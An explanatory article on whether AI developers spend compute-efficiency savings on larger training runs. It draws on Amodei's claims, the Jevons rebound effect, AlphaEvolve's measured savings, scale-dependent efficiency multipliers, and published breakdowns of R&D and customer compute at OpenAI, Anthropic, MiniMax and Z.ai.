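# Reinvestment of compute efficiency savings into larger AI training runs

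## The claim that savings become stronger models

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, and companies keep finding ways to get the same result with less. A company reinvests such a saving when it puts the freed money or computing time back into AI development. Suppose a developer plans a $100 million training run, then finds a method that halves the cost. It can train the planned model and save $50 million. It can still spend $100 million and get a model that would have cost $200 million under the old method. Or it can spend more than $100 million, because each dollar now buys more training than when it set the budget. The choice depends on how much a better model is worth to the company and how much money it can raise.

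### Compute, multipliers and effective compute

*Compute* is the computation used to develop or run AI, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations), chip-hours or dollars. In a training run, a model's internal settings are adjusted step by step to fit a body of data. The *final training run* produces the model a company releases. *R&D compute* includes that run as well as experiments, abandoned runs and the generation of synthetic data. It excludes inference, the compute used to serve customers. A method that halves the compute needed for the final run does not necessarily halve the compute needed for anything else.

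Scaling laws are the observed tendency of AI models to improve smoothly with more training compute, other things equal. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was among the first to document them. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* illustrates the pattern with invented figures. A $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points.

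Better methods shift that curve. Amodei calls the size of the shift a *compute multiplier* (*m* here), the factor by which one improvement multiplies effective compute. With m = 2, the 40% model costs $5 million and the 60% model $50 million. A developer who keeps spending $100 million instead reaches about 66%, if the invented pattern holds.

*Physical compute* (T) is the number of operations the chips perform in training. *Algorithmic efficiency* (A) is the inverse of the training compute required for a fixed level of performance, so halving the requirement doubles A. Their product, A × T, is *effective compute*, which only has meaning relative to a chosen baseline. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 guide for the research group Epoch AI, defines it the same way, as the efficiency gain times the training compute. The developer who saves $50 million has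 doubled A and halved T, and so ends with the effective compute it had planned, while the one who spends the full $100 million ends with twice as much.

A single value of m is accurate only if a method helps equally at every scale, which Ho warns may be false. He cites a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, had a 6.3x advantage over the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and a 26x advantage at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Other methods could become less helpful as runs grow. A multiplier measured in small experiments may therefore be wrong for a $100 million run.

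### What Amodei claimed

Amodei claims that companies' efficiency gains typically end up "entirely devoted to training smarter models", because a more intelligent system is so valuable. The only limit he names is the company's financial resources. He thinks people mistakenly picture AI as one product of constant quality that gets cheaper, so that the world needs fewer chips to make it.

The essay makes two distinct claims. In one passage, Amodei writes that a shift in the curve typically causes companies to "spend more, not less" on training. In another, he writes that the savings go into smarter models for "the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend". The developer with the $100 million plan would spend more than that under the first claim and still spend $100 million under the second. Amodei also expects training budgets to keep rising, but the savings don't cause increases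 that would have happened anyway.

Amodei's illustrative curve supports the same-cost claim better than the spend-more claim. Under the old method, going from $100 million to $200 million would have added about 6 points. After efficiency doubles, the same increase still adds about 6 points, but from a higher starting score. If every point is worth the same to the company, the saving gives it no new reason to raise or cut the budget. Higher spending follows only if later points are worth more than earlier ones, for example because a model that can finish a whole job sells for much more than one that nearly can. Amodei plainly believes something like this (he compares a tenfold step in compute to the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD), but it is a belief about markets that can't be derived from the scaling curve.

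He writes that every frontier company regularly discovers multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. On a $100 million run, these would save roughly $17 million, $50 million and $90 million respectively. If small multipliers compound, four of them together give slightly more than 2x. For comparison, Google DeepMind has credited its coding agent AlphaEvolve with a 1% cut in the training time of its Gemini models, a multiplier of about 1.01.

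His claim is best treated as informed testimony from an interested party. He sees Anthropic's budgets from the inside, as few commentators do. But he also runs a company that raises very large sums to buy compute, and in the essay he argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a case that would weaken if efficient methods made chips less important. He gives no example of a particular saving traced from its discovery to the next model's budget.

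He has since qualified the claim, at least by implication. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he used a simplified model of the industry in which a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising the training share to 70% would multiply training compute by only 1.4, and because returns are logarithmic, he thought the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or hiring engineers. On his coding-task curve, a factor of 1.4 adds about 3 points. The same reasoning applies to compute that a better method frees up, so "entirely" looks too strong as a general rule. He also explained the financial limit more concretely, saying that companies must commit to data centers a year or two ahead, and that one that bought $1 trillion of compute on a forecast of $1 trillion in revenue would go bankrupt if only $800 billion came in.

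### Coal, rebound and the Jevons paradox

Commentators on AI often cite a precedent from Victorian Britain. People worried that the country's coal would run short, and a common reply was that more efficient engines and furnaces would make it last. In *The Coal Question*, the English economist Jevons (1865) called this "wholly a confusion of ideas". He argued that coal was used so extensively because it had come to be used more economically.

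In his account, an industry's coal consumption is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If blast furnaces need less coal for a given yield of iron, profits rise and attract new capital, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the old ones save. His most striking figures come from Scotland, where the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its former amount while total coal consumption rose tenfold, which implies that iron output grew more than thirtyfold. The figures don't show how much of that growth the saving caused, since demand for iron could have been rising for other reasons.

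Retellings of Jevons's argument tend to omit two details. He exempted household coal, about a third of the total, because he thought that if families burned less, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations. He also saw that efficiency can create a use where none existed. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so it burned no coal. Later engines burned a great deal because they were efficient enough to be worth running.

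Economists now discuss this under the name of the rebound effect. UKERC (2007), a review from the UK Energy Research Centre, observes that savings from energy efficiency generally fall short of what engineers calculate, and that one explanation is that people use more of a service once it is cheaper. *Rebound* is the share of the expected saving that greater use cancels. For the developer with the halved training cost, the expected saving is $50 million, so

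rebound = (actual spending − $50 million) / $50 million.

| Spending after the discovery | Effective compute, relative to plan | Rebound | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 1.0x | 0% | No rebound |
| $70 million | 1.4x | 40% | Partial rebound |
| $100 million | 2.0x | 100% | Full rebound |
| $120 million | 2.4x | 140% | Jevons paradox |

The *Jevons paradox* is rebound above 100%, where greater efficiency raises total use of the resource. (UKERC calls this "backfire".) Amodei's same-cost claim is full rebound, and his spend-more claim is the paradox. Even a partial rebound gives a stronger model, as the $70 million row shows, so savings can increase capability without the paradox. The calculation also needs a baseline, which is what the developer would have spent without the method. If the budget was going to reach $120 million anyway, spending $120 million is only full rebound.

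*The Coal Question* cannot provide a reason to expect the paradox in AI. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reaches a conclusion close to Amodei's but rejects the simple appeal to Jevons. It reports that most empirical studies of modern energy use find a rebound too weak to raise total consumption, and that the strength of the effect varies widely between markets. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that demand for compute from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, is virtually unbounded as long as compute improves results. This does not follow, because an improvement may not be worth its price, and total use rises only if buyers respond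 more than proportionally to the lower cost.

### Who gains from a cheaper method

The coal analogy also leaves out that a more efficient training method can make a better product, whereas a more efficient furnace made more iron of much the same kind. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, provide a simple model that handles both possibilities. A developer's dollars buy operations at a rate that depends on the hardware, and those operations yield performance at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Their term "compute efficiency" covers both steps, so it includes gains from cheaper chips as well as from better algorithms.

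An improvement in either link has two effects. Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier whose training to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the *performance effect*, the same spending buys higher performance. Jevons's multiplying furnaces resemble the access effect, while Amodei's claim is about the performance effect.

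Both effects come from the same improvement, so large spenders can stay ahead while capabilities spread. Suppose some capability needs the effective compute that $200 million buys today. A laboratory that spends $100 million on each run reaches it after one doubling in efficiency, while a smaller company that spends $10 million needs five. After five doublings, the laboratory's $100 million buys what would have cost $3.2 billion at the start. The laboratory still has ten times the company's effective compute, and on a logarithmic curve a constant ratio means a constant gap in performance.

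The gap closes if performance has a ceiling. Amodei's illustrative curve has one, since no model can solve more than 100% of the tasks. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, the laboratory would solve 100% of them and the smaller company 80%. After another tenfold gain, both would solve 100%. Pilz and colleagues point to handwritten digit recognition, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. In a market like that, a leader has little reason to reinvest savings in training.

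The model rests on the simplifying assumptions that each developer's investment stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, leaders have raised their spending faster than others (GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023) and increasingly keep their methods secret, both of which widen their lead. But when a leader publishes a model's parameters, anyone can use it without paying to train it, which narrows the lead.

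The assumption of constant investment matters most here, because a developer whose budget never changes has a rebound of exactly 100% by construction. Pilz and colleagues therefore show how reinvestment would affect the distribution of capabilities, but their model is not evidence that companies do reinvest. The model also shows that one company's accounts may not reflect the whole response. Even if a leader reinvested none of its saving, the industry's total use of compute would still go up if the access effect brought in ten new developers.

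### Questions for judging a saving

To find out what a particular saving is worth, an assessor has to answer several questions in order, because most of the answers are needed to answer the next question.

1. How large is the saving across the whole training run, and across all R&D compute? A method can double the speed of one component and barely change the total.
2. Where does the freed compute go? The final run, experiments, customer service and idle chips are all possible.
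3. How does spending respond? The quantity to estimate is the *demand elasticity* (ε), the percentage by which purchases of effective compute rise when its price falls by 1%.
4. Do the spending records of actual developers fit that estimate, once one allows for growth that would have happened anyway?
5. How much capability does the additional effective compute buy?
6. What is that worth in money, and in months of progress, if the improvement is a *one-time saving*, meaning that it raises efficiency once and does not by itself produce further improvements?
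7. Does the stronger model then speed up research, or bring in revenue that pays for more of it? The measure is the *total feedback elasticity* (F), the percentage change in the absolute rate of algorithmic improvement that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency causes through all channels.

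## Measuring a saving across a whole training run

Developers usually measure a new method on the part of training it changes, so the saving they report can't be applied directly to a budget for the whole run.

### From one component to the whole run

A training run involves many kinds of work, such as multiplying matrices, moving data between chips and saving copies of the model in case a machine fails. Speeding up one of these does not speed up the others. Amdahl's law gives the resulting speedup of the whole run.

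Let the run take one unit of time, and let one component take a fraction f of it, so that everything else takes 1 − f. If the component becomes s times as fast, it takes f/s. The whole run then takes (1 − f) + f/s, and its compute multiplier is the old time divided by the new time:

m = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

If a component takes up a fraction f of a training run and becomes s times as fast, the share of the run saved is f × (1 − 1/s). For example, if a component takes up 20% of a $100 million run and becomes twice as fast, the saving is 10%, or $10 million, and m, the efficiency gain for the whole run, is about 1.11. Even an infinitely fast version would save only $20 million. Speeding up a component that takes less than half of a run can't double the efficiency of the whole run.

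The formula assumes that the components run one after another. On real clusters some work overlaps, for example when chips exchange data while they calculate. Speeding up a task saves no time if the run must still wait for a slower task alongside it. Timing the whole run before and after the change is therefore better evidence than the formula, which is most useful as a check.

### AlphaEvolve's 1%

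Google DeepMind has published a component figure and a whole-run figure for AlphaEvolve. In this system, Gemini models write candidate programs, automated tests score them, and the best candidates become the starting point for the next round. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which announced the system, it found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. That sped up one of Gemini's kernels by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. (A kernel here is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip.)

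The kernel's share of the run equals the share of the run saved divided by the share of the kernel's time saved. The result depends slightly on whether "23%" means the kernel's speed rose by 23% or its running time fell by 23%. Google has not published the figures in the last three columns below, which are calculated from its two numbers.

| Reading of "23%" | s | Kernel time saved | Kernel's implied share of the run | Whole-run multiplier |
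|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed rose by 23% | 1.23 | 18.7% | about 5.3% | 1/0.99, about 1.010 |
| Time fell by 23% | 1.30 | 23% | about 4.3% | 1/0.99, about 1.010 |

The multiplier is the same in both rows because it depends only on the 1%. Rounding matters more, since a reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%. That range puts m between about 1.005 and 1.015 and the kernel's share between about 2% and 8%. Google DeepMind also doesn't say whether it timed complete runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's known share. If it calculated the 1%, the table only recovers the share Google started with.

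The kernel does the same multiplication in less time, so the run uses 1% fewer chip-hours but the same number of FLOP. Chip-hours are the better unit for a budget because a developer pays for chips by the hour. In effective compute, A × T, the gain should be counted only once. If T is measured in FLOP, the freed chip time already raises T by about 1% for the same money, so A should not be raised as well.

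### Savings with different denominators

According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute resources by finding a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centers. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which sits idle unless the scheduler finds a job that fits.

The 1% and 0.7% are shares of different totals, so they can't be added to get 1.7%. The first is a share of Gemini's training, and the second is a share of everything Google computes, including services such as Search and YouTube. Suppose Google had 1,000 units of compute and used 100 of them to train Gemini (both numbers are invented). Better scheduling would recover 7 units and the faster kernel would free 1, for a total of 8 units, or 0.8% of Google's compute. Google couldn't necessarily use the 7 units to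 increase training by 7%, because spare capacity on general-purpose machines can't replace the specialized chips that train Gemini.

A 1% saving on final training runs may be a smaller saving on a developer's total R&D compute, which also includes experiments. If final runs took a quarter of that compute and the experiments gained nothing, the total would fall by 0.25%. If every experiment used the faster kernel to the same extent, the total would fall by the full 1%. Google DeepMind doesn't specify whether "Gemini's training time" includes experiments.

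A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the system's uses, gave no new figure for Gemini's training time but added results from other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemistry and drug discovery, sped up both the training and the use of its models of atomic forces about fourfold. Within Google, AlphaEvolve cut the data that the Spanner database writes for each request by 20%, and it contributed ideas for compilers that reduced the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%.

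Google DeepMind doesn't say who measured any of these gains, or how well optimized the customers' code was beforehand. The Spanner and storage figures are not about training. Klarna's result is the closest to a method that doubles training efficiency. If the speed-up covers the model's entire training run, m is 2 for that model. But Klarna may have had more waste to remove than Gemini's engineers did, so its result is weak evidence that a leading AI developer could find a similar gain.

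### Gains that change with scale

Whether a small-scale gain will hold in a large run depends partly on the kind of improvement. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish *compute-independent* improvements, which help by a similar factor at every scale, from *compute-dependent* ones, which help little or even do harm in small runs but help in large ones. To test the distinction, they trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), with and without particular methods. Each model trained for 50,000 steps on a collection of web text.

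They compared the models by *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The multiplier is the number of steps the unmodified model took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they used its best loss as the target instead.

| Method | What it does | Multiplier at 50 million parameters | Multiplier at 110 million parameters |
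|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of words | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Uses the chip's memory more efficiently | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares stored information between parts of the model | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to fewer earlier words | 0.52 | 0.96 |

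Sanderson and colleagues take these results as support for their classification. Layer normalization and rotary embeddings, which they class as compute-independent, helped at both model sizes. Multi-query and sparse attention, which they class as compute-dependent, hurt the smaller model and had almost no effect on the larger one.

The row for all three methods together is more worrying for someone setting a budget. The methods are supposed to be compute-independent, but their combined saving fell from 71% to 44% when the model roughly doubled in size. A developer that applied the small-model figure to the larger model would have overestimated the saving by more than half. Two sizes are too few to show whether the decline levels off. The runs were also short compared with full training of the larger model, which takes about 600,000 steps.

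Two of the multipliers also look wrong. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both better than the unmodified model's 3.542. By the definition above, their multipliers should be at least 1, not 0.96 and 0.93. The direction of the change may still be right, but the experiment is stronger evidence that multipliers change with scale than for any particular value.

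FlashAttention's multiplier also depends on the unit. It did not change the number of steps for the larger model, so its multiplier in the table is 1.00. But it cut the training time from 484 minutes to 320, a multiplier of about 1.5 in chip-hours.

Sanderson and colleagues cite the original tests of multi-query attention, in which the time to generate each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8, while training steps took about as long as before. This twelvefold speedup is valuable for serving customers, but it doesn't count as a training saving. The method also made the model's predictions slightly worse. If a developer has to train for longer to recover the lost quality, that extra training should be counted too.

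### Why the baseline matters

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how fast training methods had improved. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that compounds to a roughly 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed.

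In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the 22,000x came from. They removed well-known improvements from small models to see how much more compute the models then needed. Even after adding estimates from the literature for methods they hadn't tested, they could account for less than 100x at small scale. They attribute most of the remainder to improvements whose value grows with compute.

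The largest of these was the switch from LSTMs to transformers. In experiments, the part of the loss that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for a modern transformer and C^−0.067 for an LSTM, where C is training compute. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with C. The published exponents imply that the transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two amounts of compute, grows as about C^0.39, or about 2.4x for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The measured advantage was 7.9x at a modest target loss and 29x at a more demanding one.

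Most of the other improvements behaved more like fixed multipliers. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the exponent changed only from 0.093 to 0.089. The other large scale-dependent gain came from a 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data.

They extrapolate to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute that the trend among notable AI models implies for 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360x. The switch to transformers and the 2022 correction account for about 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in that total, or 88% on a logarithmic scale. The total is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from experiments with transformers of at most 29 million parameters. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485x or 35,860x, even if the curves still matched the measured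 loss at 10^16 FLOP. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much more certain than the 3,360x estimate.

Their work also shows how much a measured gain depends on the older method chosen for comparison. They consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency gain from these models appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is a constant 2x when measured against ordinary transformers. A developer that already uses transformers already has the saving from replacing LSTMs, so it should measure a new method against whatever it would otherwise use for the next run.

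Savings can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got 21.7x, but the changes together gave only 7.9x. The gap was smaller for Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, where the three separate multipliers have a product of 1.92x and the measured combination was 1.80x. Four methods that each give 1.2x in separate tests may therefore give less than 2x when combined, even though their product is about 2x.

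### Optimization that only keeps pace

Some engineering work saves a lot of compute without raising a company's efficiency from one year to the next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), illustrates this with a hypothetical company's *utilization*, the share of its chips' theoretical top speed that a training run achieves. The company runs at 60% utilization and then buys more chips. The larger cluster has trouble passing data between chips, so utilization drops to 40%. Clever engineering brings it back to 60%.

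To put numbers on this, suppose the company goes from 1,000 chips to 2,000.

| Stage | Chips | Utilization | Useful work, in chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| After the purchase | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| After the engineering fix | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

Useful work has doubled, and so has the number of chips. If the company reports the fix as a 1.5x algorithmic gain and then multiplies by the doubling in chips, it gets 3x instead of the correct 2x. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting inflates Amodei's guess that efficiency improves by about 4x a year, though he notes that he has never trained a large language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

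Without the fix, the company would have had 800 units of useful work instead of 1,200, so 1.5x is the right multiplier for deciding whether the fix was worth its cost. But it doesn't measure how much more efficient training has become since last year. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving could have the same problem. If Google has to retune its kernels for each new generation of chips, some of the 23% speedup may only offset speed the kernel would have lost in the move to new chips.

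### Benchmark speed-ups

Byrnes guesses that optimization might make a sufficiently crude first version of a training program 20x faster, but that many months later, with the easy gains gone, a speed-up of perhaps 3x would still be available. Very large speed-ups therefore often indicate that the program was slow to begin with.

Anthropic has reported a 52x speed-up on a test in which its model optimizes training code, but this figure can't be used as m in the budget for a whole production run. Using it that way would cut the cost of a $100 million model to less than $2 million. A benchmark starts from a fixed program, which may contain waste that a company's engineers removed from their own code long ago, and which may be far smaller and simpler than a program that coordinates thousands of chips. Even if the full 52x carried over to a component that takes 5% of a production run, Amdahl's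 law would give a whole-run multiplier of only about 1.05. The result does indicate how well the model can optimize code, which could make research faster.

### A checklist for a reported saving

An assessor should settle five points before using a multiplier in further calculations. The last column gives the assumptions defining the hypothetical method that doubles training efficiency.

| Check | What to establish | AlphaEvolve's 1% | The hypothetical 2x method |
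|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the developer would otherwise have used | The kernel's earlier version; how much of the gain offsets losses from new hardware is unknown | The developer's current best method |
| Denominator | The total that the percentage refers to, and its unit | Gemini's training time; whether this includes experiments is unclear | The chip-hours of the final training run |
| Scale | Whether the gain holds at the size of the planned run | Google reports it for Gemini itself, but the kernel's share of the run could change with new chips or models | 2x at the planned size |
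| Unchanged model quality | Whether the cheaper run produces an equally good model | Probably yes, since splitting a multiplication differently shouldn't change what the model learns | Equal quality |
| Overlap with other gains | What the method adds to others already in use | Keep it separate from the 0.7% fleet saving, and count it in either A or T | 2x on top of all current methods |

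## Finding where the freed compute goes

When training becomes more efficient, a developer needs fewer chip-hours for the work it had planned, but outsiders rarely see what happens to the chip-hours it saves. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it between training, research and customers. Nobody can trace an individual chip-hour through such a pool, so an assessor has to compare what the developer did with what it would have done without the saving.

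### Seven uses for freed compute

A developer can combine any of the uses below. The fourth, reinforcement learning, is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automated scorer grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

| Use | Evidence that would reveal it | What could mislead an assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A larger final run | Number of chips, days and utilization, compared with the run planned before the saving | The run may have grown because the company bought more chips |
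| An earlier finish | The planned and actual end dates | Safety testing or a delayed launch can use up the days gained |
| More experiments | Chip-hours spent on test runs, and their number and size | Published R&D totals combine experiments with final runs |
| More reinforcement learning | Chip-hours for each stage of training | Generating the attempts is inference, so records may class it differently |
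| More customer use | More text served, looser usage limits, fewer outages | New data centers have the same effect |
| Lower prices | The price of a fixed task, alongside profit margins | A model that is cheaper to serve allows the same price cut |
| Less spending | A smaller compute bill than planned, or canceled contracts | Fixed contracts can delay any cut for years |

An earlier finish is the easiest use of the savings to quantify. Epoch AI estimates that the final run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 lasted between 90 and 165 days. A 1% saving would have ended it one or two days sooner, which would rarely change a launch date. A method that doubled efficiency would have saved between 45 and 82 days.

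Some efficiency gains do reach customers. Anthropic told investors that a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, while the company's margins held steady. But this saving is in the cost of using the model. Cheaper training does not change the cost of answering a customer's question, so it gives a developer less reason to lower prices.

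Developers often can't cut their compute spending in the short run. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments however little of their capacity it uses, and its minimum purchase commitments had reached about $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026. A saving can't reduce those payments, but it could let Anthropic buy less short-term compute, which costs more per unit, or end its agreement with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027. A real cut is most likely to appear in those two areas. If a developer's total spending stays the same in the months after a discovery, its contracts may be the reason, rather than a preference for smarter models, so the 100% rebound is weak support for Amodei's claim.

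### How developers divide their compute

The final training run takes a small part of the R&D compute budget. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Spending period | Models counted | Final runs' share |
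|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | Released in 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | Released from October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The model dates lag the spending dates by about a quarter because a company pays for a model's development months before releasing it. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most final runs by dividing each run's FLOP by the speed its chips would achieve in practice, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3. They drew the uncertain inputs at random 50,000 times to see how much the estimates varied.

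The 9.6% share for OpenAI's final runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about that model's cluster than about its training FLOP, and assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The geometric midpoints of its ranges for chips, days and price give a cost of about $390 million, most of the roughly $480 million that 9.6% implies for all the final runs. The R&D total is also uncertain, because press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over multiple years, meaning that the $1 billion is one year's portion of a larger cost. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion. Four years would make it $4 billion and reduce the final runs' share to about 7%.

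MiniMax's 22.6% is less certain. Denain and Wu's 90% interval for a single video model, Hailuo 02, is $5 million to $51 million, or 4% to 36% of the company's R&D compute. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, but this overcorrects because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. The total itself may also cover the wrong period. A separate Epoch AI breakdown gives MiniMax $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the $141 million Denain and Wu give for twelve months that include those nine. If the $141 million covers only nine months, a full year of spending would be larger and the share smaller.

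Denain and Wu assume in their main text that chips reach 5–20% of their top speed during reinforcement learning, but in their appendix they assume 1–10%. Halving this utilization doubles the estimated cost of the same FLOP. These problems make the estimates too uncertain to rank the three companies reliably, but they don't threaten the finding that final runs take a minority of R&D spending. The shares are also measured in dollars. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

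Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) attributes the high spending on experiments to the need to test whether new algorithms still work at scale. Developers that can copy a leader's methods might need fewer tests. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is not.

R&D also competes with customers for compute. The available figures for the two uses come from different kinds of sources, and the percentages below are calculated from those figures.

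| Developer and period | R&D compute | Compute for customers | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (press reports) | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (prospectus) | At least $5.93 billion, including internal use of Claude | $2.38 billion, plus at most $0.64 billion for free access | At least 66% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
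| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. Audited accounts seen by the journalist Ed Zitron suggest more went to R&D. His *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, the cost of serving customers. R&D therefore made up 64% of the combined payments. The accounts don't show how much of either payment was for compute, so R&D's true share of compute could be higher or lower.

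How a developer divides additional compute is a better guide to where a saving will go than how it divides its total compute. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion. On the Tom's Hardware estimates, about $4.7 billion of the increase, or 71%, went to training, research and internal use, even though customers were asking for more than Anthropic could serve. But Anthropic had arranged much of that capacity a year or more in advance, and might treat an unexpected saving differently.

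### One percent of which budget?

A developer with roughly OpenAI's proportions in 2024 would spend $500 million of a $5 billion R&D budget on its final run. A 1% saving on that run would free $5 million. If the same improvement also sped up every experiment, it would free $50 million.

| Where the saving applies | Amount freed | Where the developer puts it | Change in final run | Change in other R&D |
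|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | $5 million | Final run | +1.0% | None |
| Final run only | $5 million | Other R&D | None | +0.1% |
| All R&D | $50 million | Each activity keeps its own saving | +1.0% | +1.0% |
| All R&D | $50 million | Final run | +10.1% | None |

In the last row, the planned run now costs $495 million. Adding the whole $50 million raises its budget to $545 million, which buys 10.1% more training than planned. More generally, if a saving of s applies to all R&D and the final run takes a share w of the budget, putting everything into the final run enlarges it by

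s / [w × (1 − s)].

The 1% saving would enlarge the final run by 4.5% with MiniMax's share and by 8.2% with Z.ai's. The smaller the final run's share, the more a developer can enlarge it with savings made elsewhere.

AlphaEvolve's 1% could belong in either half of the table, because Google DeepMind hasn't said whether it covers experiments.

The 10% is an upper limit because the freed compute must be available when the final run needs it. Suppose the run lasts three months and the developer spreads the other $4.5 billion of work evenly over the year. Only about $11 million of the savings on that work fall within those three months. Together with the $5 million saved on the run itself, that is enough to enlarge the run by about 3.3%. The developer could enlarge it further by postponing experiments until the run has ended, but it needs some of them to decide how to do the run.

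The hypothetical method that doubles the efficiency of the final run frees $250 million. The developer can use this money to double the run's effective compute or to increase its other R&D by 5.6%. If the method also doubled the efficiency of everything else, then under the formula the developer could make the final run 11 times the planned size. A developer would be very unlikely to do this, because a run that much larger would need far more chips at once and larger tests beforehand.

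### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. The comparison covers only final training runs and relies on estimates from outside OpenAI.

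A final training run has two stages. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. *Post-training* then improves its behavior and problem-solving, partly through reinforcement learning. Developers used to use about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques for reasoning models made additional post-training far more productive, so tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

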